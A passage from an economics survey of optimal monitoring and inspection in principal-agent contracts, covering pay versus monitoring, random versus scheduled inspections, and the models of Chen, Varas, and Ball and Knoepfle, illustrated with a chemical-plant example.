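With no accident penalty, this condition becomes q × W ≥ g, which is behind the fixed wage in the Shapiro–Stiglitz model. With no monitoring, it becomes the condition of Biais and colleagues. When the contract uses both, monitoring replaces part of the accident penalty, and the amount depends on W.

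At a detection rate of 0.1, or one detection per ten years of shirking, a contractor with a W of $7 million loses an expected $700,000 a year by shirking. That exceeds the $600,000 he gains, so accidents need not affect his pay. At a W of $4 million, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. Penalties for accidents have to supply the other $200,000, so each is $1 million instead of the $3 million needed without monitoring. At $1.74 million, detection contributes only $174,000, and the penalty would have to be $2.1 million, which is more than he has left. The lowest W at which he is willing to work is g/(Δλ + q), or $2 million, compared with $3 million without monitoring.

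If checks never find an honest contractor at fault, relying on them instead of accident penalties also makes his W vary less, and the owner has to credit him less for bad luck.

Piskorski and Westerfield find that monitoring benefits the principal by letting pay depend less on performance, which makes costly termination less likely. They also find that termination happens only if its costs are relatively low, and the constraint above suggests why. At any positive W, a detection rate of g/W makes accident penalties unnecessary, and W can then only grow. When W is $1.74 million, that rate is 0.35, about four times the rate needed at $7 million. An owner who would lose a great deal by closing the plant may be willing to pay for this much monitoring, while one who can replace the contractor cheaply will let the contract end.

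The principal therefore does not always watch the agents with the worst records most closely. Fahim, Gervais and Krishna (2023) note in *Monitoring in Dynamic Financial Contracts* that the optimal intensity in Piskorski and Westerfield's model first rises with W and then falls. Each unit of detection deters little when W is low, because the agent has little to lose. When W is high, termination is a distant prospect, and the principal gains little by making W steadier. In Wong's (2022) *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, where the principal can also design the signal, news of shirking likewise becomes less frequent as the job becomes more valuable to the agent.

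### Monitoring that guarantees effort

Some monitoring works even when the agent has nothing to lose (W is zero). In Chen and colleagues' model, the agent cannot shirk while the principal monitors him, and monitoring costs her a fixed amount per unit of time. Their example is Accenture's support of the computer systems of Kbank in Thailand, where the bank's own staff worked alongside the Accenture team from time to time.

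The rest of the model closely follows Biais and colleagues. While the owner is not monitoring, each accident lowers W by at least β, and she pays the contractor only at the ceiling. When the two parties are equally patient, she can do no better than to monitor exactly when W is below β. During a session she pays him nothing beyond the safety budget, and new accidents do not count against him because she knows that he is working. His W grows at the rate of interest alone until it is back at β. A session that starts at W therefore lasts

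(1/ρ) × ln(β/W).

After two accidents a year apart, W is $1.74 million and the owner monitors for five and a half years. If the second accident had come two years after the first, W would have been $2.55 million and the monitoring session would have lasted only 1.6 years. With a gap of more than two and a half years, there would have been no session. The length is random because it depends on when accidents happen, which neither party controls. The prospect of a session also motivates the contractor beforehand, because during a session W grows slowly and his next payment is many years away.

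Chen and colleagues describe a second contract that uses a lottery and costs the principal the same on average. In the example, the owner raises W from $1.74 million to $3 million with a probability of 58% and does not monitor at all. With a probability of 42%, she reduces W to zero and monitors the contractor forever. Both parties must be able to observe the draw, so Chen and colleagues suggest using the last two digits of a stock index.

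If monitoring costs $2.7 million a year, their equations give the costs below for the plant, in present value and on top of the safety budget. Because both parties discount at the same rate, W is also what the owner expects to pay the contractor.

| Situation | Future pay (W) | Expected cost of monitoring | What the owner does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, W at the ceiling | $7.0 million | $2.0 million | Pays $1 million a year |
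| Just after a first accident | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | Neither pays nor monitors |
| Just after a second accident one year later | $1.7 million | $14.9 million | Monitors for 5.5 years |

The first accident lowers her expected payments to the contractor by $3 million and raises her expected monitoring costs by $2 million, so it saves her money apart from the damage. After the second, her expected costs are about twice as high, almost all of them for monitoring. She would not start a new contractor at either extreme. Her total cost is lowest, at $7.7 million, when she initially promises him about $4.9 million. The contractor then has to run the plant for 2.3 years without an accident before she starts to pay him.

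Monitoring is worthwhile only if accidents do enough harm. Letting the contractor shirk saves the owner $3.3 million a year in monitoring costs and safety budget, but it causes 0.2 more accidents a year. If an accident costs her less than $16.5 million, she does better to let him skip the safety work whenever she would otherwise monitor him. Chen and colleagues show that the contract then has the same form as before, with the net cost of tolerating shirking in place of the cost of monitoring.

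### What tips the balance towards pay or monitoring

If monitoring is cheap enough, the principal should monitor all the time and promise the agent nothing. Chen and colleagues calculate where that stops being true. When the agent is much less patient than the principal (when ρ exceeds her discount rate by at least λ), the dividing line is a monitoring cost of

(ρ + λ) × β

per year. This is also what it costs to hold W steady at β, the lowest level at which accidents alone can motivate the agent: she pays interest of ρ × β plus the credit of λ × β for bad luck. If the contractor discounts at 20% and the owner at 10%, the line is at $900,000 a year.

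A larger gain from shirking and a smaller effect of effort on the accident rate both favour monitoring because they raise β. Frequent accidents even under a careful contractor also favour monitoring, because the owner has to compensate him for more bad luck. So does the contractor's impatience, because he puts a low value on pay that arrives years later.

Above the dividing line, the owner uses both instruments. If monitoring is expensive and she is more patient than the contractor, she may start it at a threshold α that is higher than β. Between β and α, the threat of an accident penalty would still be enough to make him work, but the higher threshold limits the length of a monitoring session because an accident can never leave him with less than α − β. The owner thus leaves the contractor with more money in order to shorten the sessions. With β at $3 million and the contractor discounting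 at 10%, a threshold of $4 million allows sessions of up to 13.9 years, and a threshold of $6 million limits them to 6.9 years.

Chen and colleagues also propose a simpler contract for principals who do not want to keep track of W. The owner pays the contractor at a constant rate until an accident happens, monitors him without pay for a fixed period, and then starts again. If the two are equally patient and monitoring costs c a year, the best rate of pay is

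ℓ* = √(λ × c × β),

provided that c is above (λ + ρ)² × β/λ, which is $1.2 million at the plant. Below that level, the first accident should lead to permanent monitoring. The formula gives the following results.

| Monitoring cost per year | Pay per year between accidents | Length of each session | Present value of pay | Present value of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.875 million | $750,000 | 11.0 years | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
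| $2.7 million | $900,000 | 6.9 years | $6 million | $9 million |
| $4.8 million | $1.2 million | 4.1 years | $9 million | $12 million |

As monitoring becomes more expensive, the owner pays more and monitors for shorter periods. The square root dampens her response, as it did for the employer choosing a detection rate under a fixed wage.

When monitoring costs $2.7 million, this simple contract costs $15 million, almost twice as much as the optimal one, because it sends in monitors after every accident, while the optimal contract often responds to an isolated accident only by cutting pay. In their numerical comparisons, Chen and colleagues likewise found the simple schedule much worse when monitoring is expensive or the two parties are about equally patient. The simple contract does at least keep the contractor working. If he were instead paid a bonus every few years for keeping accidents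 below a quota, he could stop making an effort as soon as he had used up the quota.

### Whom to watch most closely

In Chen and colleagues' model, the principal monitors the agents with the worst records, whereas in Piskorski and Westerfield's, monitoring is most intense for agents with middling records. One reason for the difference is that a lower W weakens the threat of detection only if the punishment is the loss of W. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Fahim and colleagues find a peak in a model where W has no effect on how well monitoring works.

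They distinguish retrospective monitoring, which audits past conduct and punishes misconduct, from prospective monitoring, which makes misconduct harder. They classify the monitoring studied by Piskorski and Westerfield, Orlov, and Chen and colleagues as retrospective, although Chen's sessions also prevent shirking while they last. In their model, a manager can divert cash from a firm, and the principal can pay for controls that reduce his gain from doing so. In the plant example, better controls lower g, so a smaller penalty is enough at any value of W.

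The peak in this model comes from the possibility of closure. The firm shuts down when W reaches zero, which makes the principal averse to swings in W even though she is risk-neutral. Controls are worth most to her at intermediate values of W, where that aversion is strongest. When W is high, closure is a distant risk, and when W is close to zero, the firm has little value left to protect. In Chen and colleagues' model the relationship never ends, so the principal still has a valuable project to protect, and has to monitor, even when the agent has almost nothing left to lose.

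A firm with a higher expected cash flow also gets more monitoring at every level of W, because its owners have more to protect. Fahim and colleagues use this to explain why well-governed firms tend to perform better. In their model, good prospects lead owners to spend more on governance, so the correlation overstates how much governance improves performance.

Antinolfi and Carli (2015) find a third purpose for monitoring in *Costly monitoring, dynamic incentives, and default*, which models lending. The lender monitors to limit how much the loan's terms depend on the borrower's past, so that a bad run is less likely to end a relationship worth continuing. In this model too, the probability of monitoring need not rise or fall steadily with the value promised to the borrower. They also distinguish default that leads to restructuring from default that leads to liquidation.

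Some evidence from finance fits these models. Fahim and colleagues cite work by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that venture capitalists take more control of a company after poor results and return it after good ones. Vafeas found that boards of listed companies meet more often after the share price falls. Bengtsson and Ravid found that venture capitalists tie pay more closely to performance when the company is far away and so harder to monitor, as one would expect if pay and monitoring are substitutes.

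These findings support the idea that monitoring responds to the record, but they do little to show which model is right. In all the models, monitoring can increase as a good record deteriorates. The models differ on companies close to failure, where Chen and colleagues predict the most monitoring and Fahim and colleagues predict less. A board may also meet more often in a crisis because it has more decisions to make, whether or not anyone suspects the managers of shirking.

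## The case for inspecting at random, 2006 to 2020

Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that detection arrives at random because this kept their model simple, and Piskorski and Westerfield made the same assumption about checks on an agent with a record. Neither model shows that a principal who could choose any pattern of inspections would choose a random one. She could instead publish a timetable, or concentrate inspections on a few agents and tell them so. From 2006, economists compared these policies, first for patrols across places and people, then for inspections over time.

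### Spreading patrols or concentrating them

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding enforcement to work out how much police, or examiners, should announce in advance. A patrol sees cars only as they pass, so it can detect current speeding but not past speeding. If speeding is worth 10 to a driver and the fine is 100, the driver slows down when the chance of meeting a patrol is at least 10%.

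Suppose drivers gain 10 from speeding and the fine is 100. If the police can cover 10% of the road at any time, they should spread their patrols evenly and keep the positions secret, and nobody will speed. Announcing the exact positions would deter speeding on only a tenth of the road. But if the police can cover only 5%, an even spread deters nobody, because the expected fine of 5 is less than the gain from speeding. They should instead announce that they will patrol only the northern half, which raises the chance of meeting a patrol there to 10%. Drivers will then speed only in the southern half.

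The same numbers can describe an exam that covers five of a course's 100 topics, where failing a question costs a student 100. A slow student, for whom learning a topic costs 10, will learn nothing if any topic may come up. If the teacher announces that all five questions will come from a list of 50 topics, he learns those 50. A quick student, for whom a topic costs 4, learns all 100 topics without the list and only 50 with it. Lazear therefore recommends telling students who find learning costly exactly what the test requires. Varas and colleagues summarise his result as saying that monitoring should be predictable if it is very expensive and random otherwise. They add that the choice hardly matters if fines have no limit, because rare detection is then enough, as in Becker's argument.

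Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, independently developed an argument similar to Lazear's for people who differ in what they gain from an offence. In their example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. The police cannot tell them apart and can check only 50 people. If they check people at random, each citizen has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. Suppose instead that half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and that eye colour has nothing to do with crime. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed potential offenders commit a crime.

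Concentrating patrols does not always reduce speeding. Suppose that drivers' gains from speeding are uniformly distributed between 0 and 20 and the fine is still 100. With a 5% chance of a patrol everywhere, the 75% of drivers who gain more than 5 will speed. With a 10% chance on half the road and no patrols on the other half, 50% speed on the first half and everyone speeds on the second, so the average is still 75%. Concentration reduces speeding if many drivers have gains slightly too large for evenly spread patrols to deter. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, whatever the distribution of gains, the police never need more than two levels of intensity. On a graph of the offending rate against policing intensity, mixing two intensities gives a point on the straight line between their points on the curve, and a crackdown helps wherever that line runs below the curve.

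In this model, a crackdown works because people know which group they belong to and judge their risk correctly. Some criminologists instead explain crackdowns as a bluff that leads people to overestimate the risk after the police have left. The model requires that people cannot easily switch groups, as drivers might by taking another road. It also requires that the police can commit to the plan, since officers who wanted to catch offenders would leave the brown-eyed group, where there are none.

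An arbitrary crackdown also serves as an experiment. If the police in the example could check one more person, that person would move from the unchecked group, where half offend, to the checked group, where no one does, and the expected crime rate would fall from 25% to 24.5%. Eeckhout and colleagues applied this reasoning to speed controls in the Belgian province of East Flanders, using records from 2000 to 2003 that cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The police announced some radar controls in advance and rotated them among roads and times in a fairly mechanical way, apparently without regard to where people sped most. By comparing speeding under announced and unannounced controls, Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that the lives saved by slightly more enforcement were worth about as much as the extra enforcement cost.

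An inspection on a known date deters earlier neglect only if the neglect leaves traces that last until the inspector comes.

### Effort that leaves traces

Kim's *Time to Come Clean?* (2015) compares periodic and random inspections of a firm that may fall out of compliance with environmental rules at any moment. The firm can report the failure, or wait and risk a penalty if an inspector finds it. Random inspections are not always better for the regulator than periodic ones. In cases where the firm reports only part of the time, a heavier penalty goes with more frequent inspections, whereas in Becker's model it would allow the regulator to inspect less.

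Kim compared two specific types of policy, visits at fixed intervals and visits at exponentially distributed ones, while Varas and colleagues looked for the best policy of any kind. They adapted their description of quality from Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's *Reputation for Quality* (2013), in which a firm's quality is either high or low and its reputation is the market's belief about which it is. Shocks arrive at rate λ. Each resets quality to high with a probability equal to the firm's effort at that moment, and to low otherwise. Quality stays the same between shocks.

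For the chemical plant, high quality means sound condition, and a shock might be a change of crew or equipment. At λ = 0.9, shocks come every 13 months on average. Neglecting the plant for a day does no damage unless a shock arrives that day, in which case the plant may stay unsound for a year or more.

In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, news about quality reaches the market on its own, through a Poisson process. They showed that the firm's incentive to invest weakens as its reputation improves if the market learns from good news, and strengthens if the market learns from bad news. Varas and colleagues replace the news with inspections by a regulator, who chooses the dates and publishes the results. They also cap effort at a level ā below one, so even a firm that does its best is sometimes unsound.

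The regulator imposes no fines, and the operator's only reason to work is his reputation x, the probability customers assign to his plant being sound. Suppose they pay a plant known to be sound $1.33 million a year more than one known to be unsound, and if they are unsure, they pay a share x of that premium. One unit of effort costs $600,000 a year, or k = 0.45 of the premium. In units of the premium, the operator earns x a year and pays k for each unit of effort.

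An inspection sets the operator's reputation to one if the plant is sound and to zero if it is not. The difference between the two shrinks at rate λ, because later shocks make the old result irrelevant, and the operator discounts at rate r. A sound result is therefore worth 1/(r + λ) times the annual premium more to him than an unsound one. At r = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, this is one year's premium, or $1.33 million. Future inspections do not change this figure, because his income is proportional to his reputation and the rises and falls they cause cancel out on average.

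Now consider a unit of effort during a short spell dt. It raises the chance that the plant is sound at the end of the spell by λ × dt. If the next inspection is a time T away, this advantage survives until then with probability e^(−λT), and the operator discounts what he gains from it by e^(−rT). Since T may be random, he works if

λ × E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] × 1/(r + λ) ≥ k,

where E denotes the expected value. Rearranging gives the incentive constraint

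E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ κ, where κ = k(r + λ)/λ.

(Here κ is a threshold, although it stood for a monitoring cost earlier.) The left side is the expected discount factor at the next inspection, with the shock rate added to the discount rate. It must be at least κ at every date, given what the operator then knows about the timing of the next inspection. At the plant, κ is 0.5. The constraint is the same whether or not the operator knows the plant's condition, because effort costs the same and does as much good in either case. Constant observation makes the left side equal to one, so even that would not motivate him if κ were above one. At the plant, κ would be above one if a unit of effort cost more than $1.2 million a year.

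### The longest gap and the constant rate

Under a published timetable, the operator has least reason to work on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. If the gap between visits is τ, the constraint on that day is e^(−(r+λ)τ) ≥ κ. The longest gap that keeps him working is therefore

τ = ln(1/κ)/(r + λ),

which is 0.69 years, or 8.3 months, at the plant. The regulator has to make 1.44 visits a year. If she came only once a year, on 1 January, the operator would neglect the plant until late April and then work until the next visit.

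If visits follow a Poisson process of rate m, the expected discount factor is m/(m + r + λ) at every date. Setting it equal to κ gives the lowest rate that keeps the operator working:

m* = (r + λ)κ/(1 − κ).

At the plant, this means one visit a year, 31% fewer than under the timetable. If each visit costs $20,000, the present value of the regulator's costs is $200,000, compared with $279,000 under the timetable.

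The timetable costs more because it gives the operator more incentive than he needs most of the time. His expected discount factor is 0.5 on the day after a visit, rises to 0.71 halfway through the gap, and reaches 1 just before the next visit. Random visits keep it at 0.5 throughout. The waste is greatest when κ is low, because the discount factor then starts far below 1. The following figures are for r + λ = 1.

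| Cost of a unit of effort | κ | Longest periodic gap | Periodic visits per year | Random visits per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 0.1 | 2.3 years | 0.43 | 0.11 | 74% |
| $600,000 | 0.5 | 8.3 months | 1.44 | 1 | 31% |
| $1,080,000 | 0.9 | 5.5 weeks | 9.5 | 9 | 5% |

When κ is 0.5, inspecting on a timetable takes 44% more visits than inspecting at random to produce the same effort. The difference may be smaller in practice. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making inspections of American nursing homes unpredictable increases effort as much as 10% more inspections would.

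Varas and colleagues prove that if the regulator cares only about incentives and the cost of visits, no other pattern is cheaper than random visits at a constant rate. To see why, suppose that instead of following a fixed timetable, the regulator tosses a coin after each visit to decide whether to return after 0.2 years or 1.2 years, and doesn't tell the operator the result. The present value of the cost of her next visit barely changes, but the operator's expected discount factor right after a visit rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The chance of an early visit affects him more than her because he discounts at r + λ and she discounts only at r.

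Under this policy, however, an operator who has not been inspected after 0.2 years knows that the next visit is a full year away. His discount factor drops to 0.37, and he will neglect the plant for almost four months. The regulator wants to inspect early, but she must always leave enough inspections for later to motivate an operator who has not yet been inspected. Only a constant inspection rate gives him exactly the necessary incentive at every date.

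The result also holds if the regulator and the operator have different discount rates, provided that the regulator's is below r + λ, which is 100% a year at the plant. A regulator with a higher rate would do best with a timetable, because she would gain more from postponing visits than she would lose from making more of them.

### Inspections that also inform

So far the regulator has inspected only to motivate the operator, but she may also want to know the plant's condition for its own sake. Varas and colleagues model this by making her payoff a convex function of reputation, so she prefers knowing the quality for certain to holding an intermediate belief about it.

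One example is a choice between two schools. Everyone knows that school A is low quality, while school B is good with probability x. Students weigh expected quality against distance, and their total welfare is x²/4 + x/2 − 1/12. If x is one half, welfare is 0.229. If an inspection revealed B's quality before students chose, welfare would be 0.667 when B is good and −0.083 when it is bad, or 0.292 on average. Welfare rises because more students choose B when it is good and fewer choose it when it is bad.

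An inspection made just after another one reveals nothing new. The value of inspecting again rises as shocks accumulate, quickly at first and then more slowly. If ā is 0.5 and λ is 0.9, a new inspection of school B would bring students 36% of the maximum gain after three months, 83% after a year and 97% after two years. Random inspections at a constant rate sometimes fall within weeks of each other, which a regulator who values information would like to avoid.

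In Varas and colleagues' main theorem, the best compromise is for the regulator, after each inspection, either to set a fixed date for the next one or to leave the firm alone for a fixed period s, no longer than the longest periodic gap. At the end of that period, she inspects with probability A. If she does not, the next inspection comes at random, at the constant rate m*.

The incentive constraint determines A. At the end of the quiet period, the operator's discount factor is 1 if an inspection happens and κ if it does not, because m* is the rate that keeps it at κ. Seen from the day after the last inspection, the constraint holds exactly if

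e^(−(r+λ)s) × [A + (1 − A) × κ] = κ,

and therefore

A = κ × (e^((r+λ)s) − 1)/(1 − κ).

The longer the regulator goes without inspecting the operator, the more likely an inspection must be at the end of that period. For the plant, the formula gives the following policies.

| Inspection-free period | Chance of inspection at its end | Average visits per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 28% | 1.04 |
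| 6 months | 65% | 1.17 |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 1.44 |

A quiet period of three months rules out the least informative visits and takes only 4% more inspections than the constant rate. Extending it from 6 to 8.3 months takes another 23%. The value of waiting grows ever more slowly, so at some point it no longer justifies the extra inspections. From then on, the regulator's problem is again to keep the operator working with as few inspections as possible, so the policy ends in a constant rate.

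A regulator who oversees many plants can run the policy with two lists. Suppose she has 100 plants and uses a six-month quiet period. At any time, about 59 plants are on the first list, of recently inspected plants, which she does not inspect. When a plant's six months are up, she inspects it with a probability of 65% and restarts its quiet period. Otherwise, she moves it to the second list, which holds about 41 plants. She picks plants from that list at random, regardless of how long they have been there. She makes about 117 visits a year, 76 at the end of quiet periods and 41 from the second list.

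Purely periodic inspection is best if inspections are cheap enough or the operator needs little motivation. If visits are so cheap that the regulator wants one every four months just to stay informed, the operator already has more than enough reason to work, and randomising would only make her information worse. As visits or effort become more expensive, the best policy changes from a timetable to a mixture of scheduled and random visits, and if visits are very expensive, to random visits at a constant rate with no quiet period. Random visits are also part of the best policy when there is little to learn, as when a hard-working firm is almost always sound and a good result will very probably still be true a year later.

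The same kind of policy is optimal if quality varies continuously, following a Brownian motion that tends to return to a level set by effort, and the regulator dislikes uncertainty about quality. The policy then depends on the cost of a visit relative to the loss from the uncertainty it removes. In one example from Varas and colleagues, the quiet period is 0.16 years, while the longest gap between periodic inspections is 0.54 years. Their formulas imply that the regulator inspects with a probability of 24% at the end of the quiet period, and otherwise at random at a rate of 1.3 visits a year.

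Varas and colleagues see these patterns in real inspections. American aircraft must pass an inspection every 12 calendar months, and learning about a hazard in time to prevent a crash is valuable in itself. American restaurant hygiene inspectors, by contrast, generally come at random, which prevents last-minute cleaning. The quiet period can also depend on the last result. English inspectors returned to inadequate schools every two years and to outstanding ones every five, which would be optimal if information about bad schools is more valuable. These examples are only suggestive, because Varas and colleagues did not measure the value of information in any of them, and there are other possible explanations, such as that inspections are a burden and a longer gap is a reward for good work.

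### Commitment, full effort and no fines

The saving from random inspection depends on whether the regulator can commit to it. The operator notices if she misses a scheduled visit, but if she never makes the random visits she promised, he may be unable to tell this from luck for a long time. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, study a similar model in which the agent reports his own failures and the principal can fine him. Random inspections lower her costs if she can commit to them, but otherwise she can do as well with a timetable. They offer this as another explanation for the fixed dates of aircraft inspections.

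Varas and colleagues also consider only policies that keep the firm working at all times. This rules out the harsh punishment of ending inspections for good after a bad result. The firm could then never restore its reputation and would stop working, much as if it had lost its licence. If a diligent firm almost never fails an inspection, the regulator will rarely have to carry out this threat, and Varas and colleagues expect the best policy to include it. They doubt that a government could treat a public school this way, because the neighbours would be unlikely to accept a permanently bad one.

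The model also leaves out fines. Varas and colleagues expect that moderate fines would favour timetables, because they would supply part of the incentive and leave the regulator freer to time her visits to gather information. They did not solve this case, partly because a limited fine is hard to define. If the law caps only the fine per inspection, the regulator can return the next day and fine the firm again.

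Two further assumptions keep the incentive constraint simple. The first is that income is proportional to reputation. If diners instead avoided every restaurant whose reputation for hygiene was below some standard, a restaurant below it would have nothing to lose from an inspection and might gain customers. The frequency of inspections would then be a reward or a punishment in itself, and Varas and colleagues think this would probably favour inspecting on a timetable. The second assumption is that the regulator learns only from her own visits. If accidents or complaints also revealed low quality, she should often inspect more after such news and less as a firm's reputation improves, because the fear of bad news already motivates a firm with a good reputation. Even under all these assumptions, the gain from randomising depends on what an inspection reveals. In this model, it reveals the plant's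 condition on the day, whether good or bad.

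## When scheduled inspections are cheaper, 2023 to 2026

Some inspections can uncover past misconduct even if the agent has behaved well since, as when an auditor discovers that money disappeared a year ago. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, studied such inspections on projects that may end at any moment. They found that scheduled inspections are cheaper than random ones if the agent's main task is to achieve something, such as a discovery, but that random inspections can be cheaper if his main task is to prevent something, such as an accident.

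### How shirking changes the length of a project

In Ball and Knoepfle's model, an agent works or shirks on a project until it ends. While he works, a breakthrough arrives at rate λ_G, and while he shirks, a breakdown arrives at rate λ_B. Both events are public, and either one ends the project. The principal wants him to work throughout and pays a fixed cost for each inspection. If an inspection exposes past shirking, she ends the project and he gets nothing more. She has to commit to her policy only up to the next inspection, because each inspection he passes returns them both to their initial situation.

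The agent's net income is u_1 a year if he works and u_0 if he shirks. Since ending a relationship at some rate is equivalent to adding that rate to the discount rate, working forever is worth U_1 to him, and shirking forever without inspections is worth U_0:

U_1 = u_1/(λ_G + r) and U_0 = u_0/(λ_B + r).

The principal needs inspections only if U_0 is larger than U_1. Two examples show how this can come about.

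A company employs a chemist to find a better catalyst. If he works, he finds one after two years on average (λ_G = 0.5), and if he shirks, nothing goes wrong (λ_B = 0). The company may cancel the project for unrelated reasons, at a rate of 0.4 a year. Adding a 10% discount rate gives r = 0.5. He earns $200,000 a year. Effort costs him the equivalent of $50,000 a year, but a $100,000 bonus for a breakthrough is worth $50,000 a year to him on average, so his net income is the same whether he works or shirks. But working is worth $200,000 to him in total and shirking $400,000, because finding the catalyst would end his job.

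In the second example, an accident closes the chemical plant for good. As before, accidents happen at a rate of 0.1 a year if the operator does the safety work and 0.3 if he does not. The accidents that happen even with the safety work raise r from 0.1 to 0.2, the extra accidents from shirking make λ_B = 0.2, and there are no breakthroughs. The operator makes $250,000 a year after all costs if he does the work. Shirking saves him $600,000 a year, but the extra accidents cost him an average of $50,000 a year, at $250,000 each on top of the lost plant. Working is therefore worth $1.25 million and shirking $2 million.

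An inspection can punish a shirker only if it takes place while the project is still running. Shirking prolongs the chemist's project, so a shirking chemist becomes, in effect, more patient and cares about distant inspections more than his employer does. Shirking shortens the operator's project, so a shirking operator becomes, in effect, less patient and cares about distant inspections less than the regulator does.

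The discount factor is a convex function of time, so uncertainty about the inspection date raises its expected value, because an early inspection increases the factor more than an equally late one reduces it. Uncertainty therefore makes the threat of punishment a stronger deterrent to shirking, but it also makes the inspection more expensive for the principal. Which effect is larger depends on whether the principal or the agent discounts faster.

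### Why research calls for a timetable

Suppose first that inspections are perfect, meaning that they expose any shirking since the project began. An agent who shirks until the next inspection, at time T, collects U_0 × (1 − e^(−(λ_B + r)T)) and then loses everything. For working to be at least as good, it must be true that

E[e^(−(λ_B + r)T)] ≥ μ, where μ = (U_0 − U_1)/U_0.

The threshold μ is the share of U_0 that the agent gives up by working. It is 0.5 for the chemist and 0.375 for the operator.

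The principal expects the agent to work, so she discounts the cost of the next inspection at λ_G + r. If each inspection costs 1, the expected present cost of the next one is E[X], where X = e^(−(λ_G + r)T) and T is the time until that inspection. After the inspection she faces the same problem again, so her total cost K satisfies K = E[X] × (1 + K), which gives K = E[X]/(1 − E[X]).

Ball and Knoepfle solve the problem by letting her choose X instead of T. The shirker's discount factor is then a power of X, and the problem becomes

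minimise E[X] subject to E[X^a] ≥ μ, where a = (λ_B + r)/(λ_G + r).

If λ_G is larger than λ_B, the exponent a is below one and X^a is concave. Replacing an uncertain X with its average then increases the deterrent without changing the principal's cost, so she should fix the date in advance.

For the chemist, a is 0.5, so X^a is the square root of X. A review after 17 months has X = 0.25, and the shirker's discount factor is 0.5, exactly what the constraint requires. If the company instead tosses a coin to choose between a review after 10 months (X = 0.45) and one after three years (X = 0.05), its expected cost is still 0.25, but the shirker's discount factor falls to 0.45 on average, so the chemist will shirk.

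A review every 17 months costs the company a third of the price of one review in present value (0.25/0.75). Reviews at a constant random rate would have to average 0.5 a year and would cost half the price of a review, which is 50% more. The timetable is cheaper despite having more reviews per year, 0.72 against 0.5, because the company often never has to hold the first one. If the chemist works, the project has only a 29% chance of still running after 17 months, compared with 57% if he shirks. A random review may come in the first few weeks, when the project is almost certainly running whether he works or shirks.

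The calculation assumes that u_0 is at least as large as u_1. If the company doubles the bonus to $200,000, u_1 rises to $250,000, and the chemist's best way to cheat changes. He now does better to shirk for the first 17 months and then work than to shirk until the review, because a breakthrough would earn him the bonus and end the project before anyone reviews it. To deter this plan, the company must hold a review every 22.8 months, instead of the 23.5 months that the simple formula gives. Ball and Knoepfle prove that a timetable is still optimal in such cases.

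They relate their result to earlier work on research contracts, where principals generally benefit from setting a fixed deadline. The reason is similar, since shirking prolongs the project and a deadline makes prolonging it less valuable. There are exceptions, such as when the agent can hide a breakthrough. Green and Taylor found in 2016 that if a project needs two breakthroughs and the agent observes the first privately, a random deadline for the first gives him a reason to report it at once.

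### Why maintenance calls for surprise

If λ_B is larger than λ_G, the exponent a is above one, so X^a is convex and uncertainty strengthens the deterrent. For the plant operator, a is 2. The longest gap that deters him under a timetable is 2.5 years, which gives X = 0.61. Tossing a coin to choose between a visit after six months and one after 5.7 years costs the regulator the same but raises the shirker's discount factor from 0.375 to 0.46.

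If the operator could cheat only by shirking until the next inspection, the regulator would spread the dates as far apart as possible, inspecting almost at once with a probability of 37.5% and otherwise never. This would take 0.6 inspections in total, compared with 1.58 for the timetable.

However, the operator can also work first and shirk later. Under the extreme policy, he works for a moment, sees that no inspector has come, and shirks from then on without risk. The coin toss fails for the same reason.

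The constraint therefore has to hold at every date, and as in the model of Varas and colleagues, the cheapest way to achieve this is a constant inspection rate. Setting the shirker's expected discount factor, m/(m + λ_B + r), equal to μ gives

m* = (λ_B + r) × μ/(1 − μ).

For the plant, m* is 0.24, or one visit every 4.2 years on average, and the total cost is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2 inspections.

| Agent | Longest gap under a timetable | Cost of timetable | Lowest random rate | Cost of random inspection |
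|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 17 months | 0.33 | 0.50 a year | 0.50 |
| Plant operator | 2.5 years | 1.58 | 0.24 a year | 1.20 |

The present value of the regulator's costs is 1.2 times the cost of one inspection under random inspection and about 1.58 times under scheduled inspection. If a visit to the plant costs $20,000, these come to $24,000 and about $31,600.

When λ_G and λ_B are equal, a equals one and the two policies cost the same. If the parties have different discount rates, the cheaper policy depends on how λ_G plus the principal's rate compares with λ_B plus the agent's. A patient regulator dealing with an impatient operator thus has a further reason to inspect at random.

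Ball and Knoepfle add that choosing the right inspection pattern can save an arbitrarily large share of the cost. Their formulas show this for maintenance when the temptation to shirk is small. If shirking were worth only 1% more to the plant operator than working, random inspection would cost less than a fifth as much as the timetable. For research, the formulas imply that random inspection never costs more than about 2.7 times as much as the best timetable. If λ_G rises while U_0 and U_1 stay fixed, u_1 eventually exceeds u_0 and the simple formula for the longest gap no longer applies, so the ratio's apparent growth without bound in that case does not contradict this limit.

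Some common practices fit the theory. Venture capitalists often release money in stages after checks on announced dates, while American law forbids advance notice of mine inspections. Aircraft inspections are an exception, because they follow a timetable even though they are also meant to prevent breakdowns. One reason, besides the value of information, may be that inspectors sometimes miss past neglect.

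### Inspections that can miss the evidence

In the general version of Ball and Knoepfle's model, shirking leaves traces at rate δ. The traces never disappear and inspectors always find them, so an agent who has shirked for a time s passes the next inspection with probability e^(−δs).

A regulator who inspected the plant continuously would still catch a shirking operator only at rate δ. Inspections can therefore deter shirking only if δ exceeds (λ_B + r) × (U_0 − U_1)/U_1, which is 0.24 a year at the plant. This threshold equals m*, because when inspections are perfect and visits are random, a shirker is caught at the inspection rate.

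Imperfect inspections also make it wasteful to inspect twice in quick succession. If δ is 1 a year and the operator shirks for a month after passing an inspection, he will pass another one with a probability of 92%. A shirker whose next inspection comes at time T now loses

e^(−(λ_B + r)T) × (U_0 − U_1 × e^(−δT))

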